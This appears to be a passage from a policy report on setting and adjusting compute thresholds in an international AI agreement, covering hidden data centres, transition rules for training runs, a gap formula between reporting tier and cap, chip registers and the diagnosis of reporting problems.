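Below some level, a cap no longer constrains anyone willing to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. The table lists the outward signs they describe and how long each site would take to reach two of the proposed caps at 40% utilisation.

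| Hidden site | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, unusual for the building's size | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 H100s | air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 H100s | ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 289 days | 790 years |

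The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test, in which software searched a set of satellite images and found every data centre above that size but missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that intelligence agencies may do better. But they can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the builders deliberately hide them, which nobody in the test was trying to do.

Satellites already can't enforce a cap of 10^24, because a site just too small for them to find could exceed it in three days. Scher and colleagues rely instead on chip registers, sales records, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would allow at most 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, unless the council agreed to more. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than a tenth of a megawatt, so inspectors would need very good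 tips about which sites to visit.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP has more room to fall. If negotiators want any site that satellites might miss to need at least a year to exceed the cap, they can't lower it below about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Cutting the cap threefold each year would bring it to that level in just under two years.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the authority tracks every new chip, it needs to search only for those that were hidden when the agreement began. Their production figures suggest that up to about a million chips have no known owner. Hidden chips also wear out, and Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years. But efficiency gains could easily outpace these losses. If half the hidden chips failed within four years, a threefold annual gain would make each remaining chip 81 times as useful over the same period.

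Barnett similarly argues that governments can respond to better algorithms by lowering the compute threshold, and to training across scattered sites by limiting the size or memory of unmonitored clusters, but that each step makes monitoring more intrusive. If one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably be unworkable. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Indexing therefore gives governments time for other measures but can't replace them.

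The rule should specify where it stops. For the lower pair of lines, a floor of 10^21 FLOP on the reporting tier seems about right, since a run of that size takes a month on one H100 and costs around $1,400. Starting from 10^22 FLOP, the tier would reach the floor after 2.1 years of threefold annual cuts, or 5.7 years of 1.5-fold annual cuts. The cap could then keep falling alone until it was 10 times the reporting tier, which would take as long again. Well before then, the agreement should require the parties to meet and decide whether to restrict research further, monitor much smaller clusters or accept more risk.

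### Runs under way when a line moves

A developer might be halfway through a lawful run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP when the cap falls from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23. Without a transition rule, Scher and colleagues' draft would require the developer's government to halt the run.

For scheduled cuts, the cap on the day a run ends should apply, because the developer knew that figure when planning the run. This also stops developers from starting large runs in December to beat the January cut. The rule matters most under a cap of 10^27, where a run at the limit takes 100,000 H100s more than nine months and would often still be under way when the cap changes.

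If the panel orders a larger cut than scheduled, developers can't have planned for it. Runs that already have approval could keep the scheduled cap for up to 90 days. If efficiency triples each year, it would improve by a factor of only about 1.3 in that time. The developer shouldn't be able to enlarge the run or extend the deadline.

An emergency cut has to apply at once, or it would not cover the training run that prompted it. The developer should pause the run, save the partly trained model and let inspectors secure it while the authority decides. If the pause leaves 1,000 rented H100s idle for 30 days, it costs about $1.4 million, as much as an entire run of 10^24 FLOP, though the developer could use the chips to run existing models. If the authority finds nothing wrong, it might have to compensate the developer, so that developers have less reason to hide problems.

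When the reporting tier falls, some small runs already underway become reportable. Their developers could file a short notice before a scheduled cut takes effect, or within two weeks of an unscheduled one.

Models that developers finished lawfully under an older, higher cap are harder to deal with. Barnett points out that nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, so a rule requiring deletion would be largely unenforceable. A more workable rule would treat the models that newly exceed the cap each year as Scher and colleagues treat models older than the agreement, with a separate cap on further training that falls along with the others.

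## Combining the requirements: a worked example and the signs of a badly set gap

A formula can combine the allowances for measurement error, better algorithms and warning time. For a cap of 10^25 FLOP that negotiators review every year, the formula gives a gap of about 34, or about 114 if algorithms improve very quickly. The usual gap of 100 is reasonable if reviews come every two years. But no gap gives enough warning of a run on a very large cluster, so an agreement also needs advance notice.

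### The formula

g ≥ exp(1.645 s) × a^T × G^L

This calculation is original to this report. The first factor is the guard band, a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and G is the yearly growth in a developer's runs. T is the number of years between threshold reviews, and L is the number of years of warning the authority wants before a developer's runs reach the cap.

The factors multiply because each one applies to what remains after the others. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP, a is 3, and a yearly review due tomorrow will lower the cap to 3.3 × 10^24. A developer whose runs grow fivefold a year will reach the new cap in a year if its runs now use 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If s is 0.5, the developer might measure such a run as only 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The reporting tier therefore can't be higher than that, so the cap must be at least 34 times the tier. Error accounts for 1.2 doublings of that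 gap, efficiency for 1.6 and growth for 2.3.

The formula is a little cautious, because it assumes that the developer undercounts badly, grows at full speed and files its first report just before a review. It also works only when T is at least as long as L. If the authority wants a year of warning but reviews the cap every quarter, the four small cuts in that year together lower the cap as much as one yearly cut would, so T should be set equal to L.

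### A cap of 10^25 FLOP

This example uses a cap of 10^25, which Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible initial ceiling. It assumes that s is 0.5, so 95% of counts fall within a factor of 2.7 of the truth, which is less accurate than most developers should manage with their own records. It also assumes that runs grow fivefold a year and that the authority wants one year of warning.

| Time between reviews | a | Gap | Reporting tier (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the tier | Reports a year |
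|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 34 | 2.9 × 10^23 | $410,000 | 140–1,100 |
| 1 year | 10 | 114 | 8.8 × 10^22 | $120,000 | 270–3,600 |
| 2 years | 3 | 102 | 9.8 × 10^22 | $140,000 | 260–3,200 |
| 2 years | 10 | 1,140 | 8.8 × 10^21 | $12,000 | 890–36,000 |

The costs assume $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. The report counts assume that 32 runs a year would otherwise exceed the cap, which matches the increase during 2026 in Kumar and Manning's median count of models above 10^25 FLOP. They also assume that each tenfold reduction in the tier multiplies the number of runs above it by 3 to 10.

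At a tier of 2.9 × 10^23, most reports would come from companies, funded start-ups and a few rich research institutes. The two tiers just under 10^23 would bring in more university groups. Those tiers are close to the threshold in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which treat 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a lot of training data. The Commission changed the figure it had proposed in its consultation after deciding that its example models below 10^23, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not the kind the law should cover. A tier of 8.8 × 10^21 would cover those groups and many doctoral students.

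These calculations leave out the leading companies. Many of those companies had already passed this cap by mid-2025, according to Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, so they would have to stop large training runs on the first day. Only the developers behind them would get the year of warning.

### Reviewing more often instead of widening the gap

Each extra year between reviews multiplies the gap by a. Reviewing every year instead of every two years narrows the gap from 102 to 34 if a is 3, and from 1,140 to 114 if a is 10. With reviews every three years, the gap would have to be 307 even if a is 3.

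Frequent review usually takes less work overall. In the example where a is 3, yearly reviews would mean between 120 and 2,200 fewer reports a year, and would require one meeting, or none if the agreement sets the cuts in advance. Reviewing more than once a year helps only if the authority can accept less warning. With quarterly reviews and three months of warning, a gap of 4.5 would be enough.

The review still has to get the size of the cut right. At the top of the range Barnett cites, a 60-fold gain each year, even yearly reviews would need a gap of about 680. Gains may also arrive in bursts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying training runs without slowing research builds up a stock of unused improvements that could take effect suddenly once someone is allowed to train.

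### What would justify a gap of 100

Several sets of assumptions lead to a gap near 100:

- Reviews come every two years and a is 3 (a gap of 102).
- Reviews come every year and a is 10 (114).
- Reviews come every year and a is 3, but one developer's runs can grow 15-fold in a year (102).
- Research restrictions hold a to 1.5, and the authority wants two years of warning (128).

A 15-fold increase has a precedent. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok-2 and 4.6 × 10^26 for its successor, Grok-3.

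If Scher and colleagues' thresholds changed only at the conference they schedule every three years, a gap of 100 would give a year of warning as long as *a* was no more than about 2.1. Keeping *a* that low seems achievable with their research restrictions but unlikely without them. So a gap of 100 is sensible for a range of agreements, although nobody seems to have derived it this way. It is wider than necessary for an agreement with yearly reviews, moderate progress and developers who grow steadily.

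### The single-run check

The formula covers growth over successive runs, so a single run needs its own check. Suppose the authority needs 60 days to review a report and order a halt. At 40% utilisation, about 4,800 H100s would take 60 days to reach the cap of 10^25 FLOP. Any larger cluster would reach it sooner, so no gap would give the authority enough time. With 100,000 H100s, the run would pass a reporting tier of 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP after two hours and the cap after less than three days.

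Developers of runs this size can give notice beforehand. The EU AI Act has a similar duty for models above its own 10^25 threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission's reasoning is that large runs need "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summary confirms that the duty can arise before training ends.

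The European deadline would be too late for a cap, because a developer with 100,000 H100s could decide to train, finish the run and still have more than a week left to report it. The rule in this example should require notice 60 days before any reportable run on more than 4,800 H100s. It could apply to somewhat smaller clusters too, because the 60 days would otherwise start only when the run passed the reporting tier, and because some developers reach more than 40% utilisation.

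### Adding a third line inside the band

A third threshold, between the reporting tier and the cap, could mark where full files are required instead of short notices. This would reduce the reporting work while preserving the warning.

The middle line can be set with the same formula, leaving out the growth factor. That factor is included only so the authority can see who is getting bigger, and a short notice is enough for that. The remaining factors give 2.3 × 3 = 6.8, which puts the middle line at about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A run above that line might exceed the cap after a bad undercount and the next yearly cut, so it deserves a closer look.

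With a gap of 34, and the same one-hour notices and 83-hour files as before, the third line cuts developers' total hours by 65% if runs become three times as common with each tenfold decrease in size, and by 81% if they become ten times as common. With the third line in place, lowering the reporting tier to widen the outer gap to 114, which guards against an a of 10, adds only 3% to the hours in the first case and 16% in the second.

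A third threshold suits Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement less well, because its inspectors need to see the code. It also gives developers one more threshold to stay just below.

### A narrow compute gap with registered clusters

Negotiators could instead set the reporting tier at 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a gap of 6.8, and learn about growing developers from a register of chips. Only the 50 to 190 runs a year that would cost about $2 million or more would need reports.

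The register would have to include quite small clusters. About 790 H100s could reach the 10^25 FLOP cap in a year, and about 260 could do so after the cap's first threefold cut. The revoked 2023 US executive order set its cluster threshold far higher, at 10^20 operations per second with network connections above 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That is roughly 100,000 H100s, enough to reach the cap in under three days. Scher and colleagues' definition would easily cover the clusters in this example. It starts at 16 H100s and counts separate machines as one cluster if they are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second.

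The register would be hard to fill in. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s. The number with enough power for 1,000 H100s could be between 1,325 and 30,000, although many of those sites hold no AI chips. They also report that Epoch AI traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of them. So the authority would know who owned most chips long before it knew where they were.

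If owners update the register every 90 days, somebody could install 3,200 H100s the day after an update and reach the cap before the next one. Owners should therefore register new clusters before switching them on.

The biggest weakness is that a register lists the owner of a cluster, who may be renting it to someone else. A start-up that has never trained anything could rent 10,000 registered H100s and reach the cap in 29 days without any change to the register. To catch this, cloud companies would have to report their large customers too.

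Regular audits of how companies use their chips could partly solve this problem. Lifland argues that nearly any limit on AI development requires checks on both how many chips a company has and what it does with them, because the obvious way to cheat is to use chips nobody is watching. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every job and publish audited totals, perhaps every two weeks. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

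That would be good enough for their purpose of limiting the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable. It is much too coarse to enforce a cap of 10^25 FLOP on a large company. If a company had a million H100s and auditors could not account for 6% of them, the missing chips could do 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks, enough for almost three runs at the cap. For a company with 10,000 H100s, the same error would hide only 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

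Judging by this case, the third line is the better choice for an agreement that has to pick one, because it still applies when the developer moves from one cluster to another. An agreement that already needs a register to find hidden chips could reasonably use the narrow gap if it also tracks who rents the chips.

### If almost nobody reports

The reporting tier in this example should produce at least 140 reports a year. If an authority receives only ten, the tier is probably too high, and the gap is too narrow to show who is growing.

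But developers may be ignoring the rule. When enforcement of the EU's duty to publish summaries of training data began in August 2026, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AIAL, 2026) found 39 summaries, only one of them from a Chinese developer, and estimated that another 20 were missing. Lowering the line would not have produced the missing summaries.

The authority can compare its reports with cloud bills, chip registers and public lists of models. If it finds unreported runs above the tier, it should enforce the rule before moving the tier. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its powers, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the authority finds no unreported runs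 above the tier, it should lower the tier.

### If reports outrun staff

If officials receive more reports than they can review, the obvious cause is a tier set too low for the number of officials. The other possibility is that the whole industry is growing, in which case any fixed tier would eventually produce too many reports. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023.

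Sorting the reports by the size of the run helps to distinguish a gap that is too wide from a shortage of staff. If most reports describe runs near the bottom of the band, the gap is probably wider than the authority can handle. If the number of reports is rising at every size, the authority needs more staff.

Either way, it should try short notices for small runs before raising the tier. In the example, doubling the tier would remove about a third of the reports if runs become three times as common with each tenfold decrease in size. It would also shorten the warning time for a developer growing fivefold a year by about five months.

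### If runs gather just below a line

Some runs will always fall just below the reporting threshold, so the authority needs to know how many to expect. If lowering the threshold tenfold triples the number of runs above it, runs within a factor of two below the threshold should outnumber those within a factor of two above it by about 1.4 to 1. If lowering it tenfold multiplies the number by ten, the ratio should be 2 to 1. A ratio of 5 to 1 would suggest that developers are shrinking runs, splitting them or understating their compute to avoid reporting.

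Bad estimates can create the same pattern. When Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its test scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to move many models across a line. It put Inflection-2.5 exactly on the 10^25 FLOP line. The developer's statement implied 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI reasoned that the model must have used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. The authority should therefore check developers' logs or cloud bills before accusing anyone.

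If developers really are keeping runs just below the reporting tier to avoid it, moving the tier will only change where those runs cluster. It would be better to lighten the reporting requirement, add together the compute of runs that contribute to the same model, and audit a random sample of runs below the tier. A cluster just below the cap is less suspicious, since the cap forces ambitious developers to stop there, but those runs deserve the most careful measurement.

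### If capable models appear below the reporting tier

Efficiency has probably improved faster than the schedule assumed. The remedy is to lower both the reporting tier and the cap, because lowering only the reporting tier would reveal the new models but leave bigger ones legal.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four other ways to make a capable model with little new training, all identified in a paper by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers. Lower thresholds are a poor response to the last, since it needs no extra training. *Beyond Training* also finds that none of the existing threshold regimes it examines attaches duties to the compute used to run a model.

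The authority should ask for the model's ancestry and test it with a fixed amount of compute per answer. If a model trained from scratch still does unusually well, efficiency is the likely cause. If its performance depends on an older model, the agreement should count the inherited compute or tighten its limit on further training. If its performance depends on long answers, the parties need a separate rule for running models. A power to designate dangerous models individually, like the one the Commission has under Article 52, would let the authority act on a model that falls below every compute threshold.

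Falling prices are a bad test here. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites yearly declines of 9-fold to 900-fold in the price of a fixed level of capability, but these also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes models cheaper to run.

### If developers reach the cap without earlier reports

One missed warning could be bad luck, but several suggest that developers are scaling up their runs in bigger steps than the formula allows for. If their earlier runs were just below the reporting tier, a wider gap would have caught those runs. The authority can estimate the new width by replacing G^L with the largest step it has seen.

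A new company with enough money can rent a large cluster and make its first training run its biggest. Widening the gap doesn't help in that case, because there is no earlier run to report. The remedy is to require developers to give notice before they start training and to wait for approval.

The developer may also have trained smaller models above the tier without reporting them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the existing regimes have no independent technical way to check whether developers have disclosed every relevant run or counted its compute accurately. Purchase records and cloud bills from the previous two years should show whether the developer used enough chips to owe a report. If it did, the authority should investigate the developer and keep the gap unchanged.
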